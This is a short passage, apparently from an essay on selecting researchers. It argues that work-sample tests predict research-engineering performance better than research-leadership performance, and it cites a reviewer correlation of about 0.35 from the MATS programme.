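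For research engineers, the general figures are a reasonable starting point, because a few hours of debugging or building an experiment resemble the job and a supervisor can soon see whether the work is good. The figures are much less reliable for someone who will choose research problems, because a four-hour proposal includes the choice of a problem but not the months of work that show whether the choice was good. MATS's human reviewers achieved a correlation of about 0.35, close to the revised figure for work samples, but they were predicting a mentor's opinion within the programme. No one yet knows whether any of these methods predicts the quality of a researcher's work five years later.
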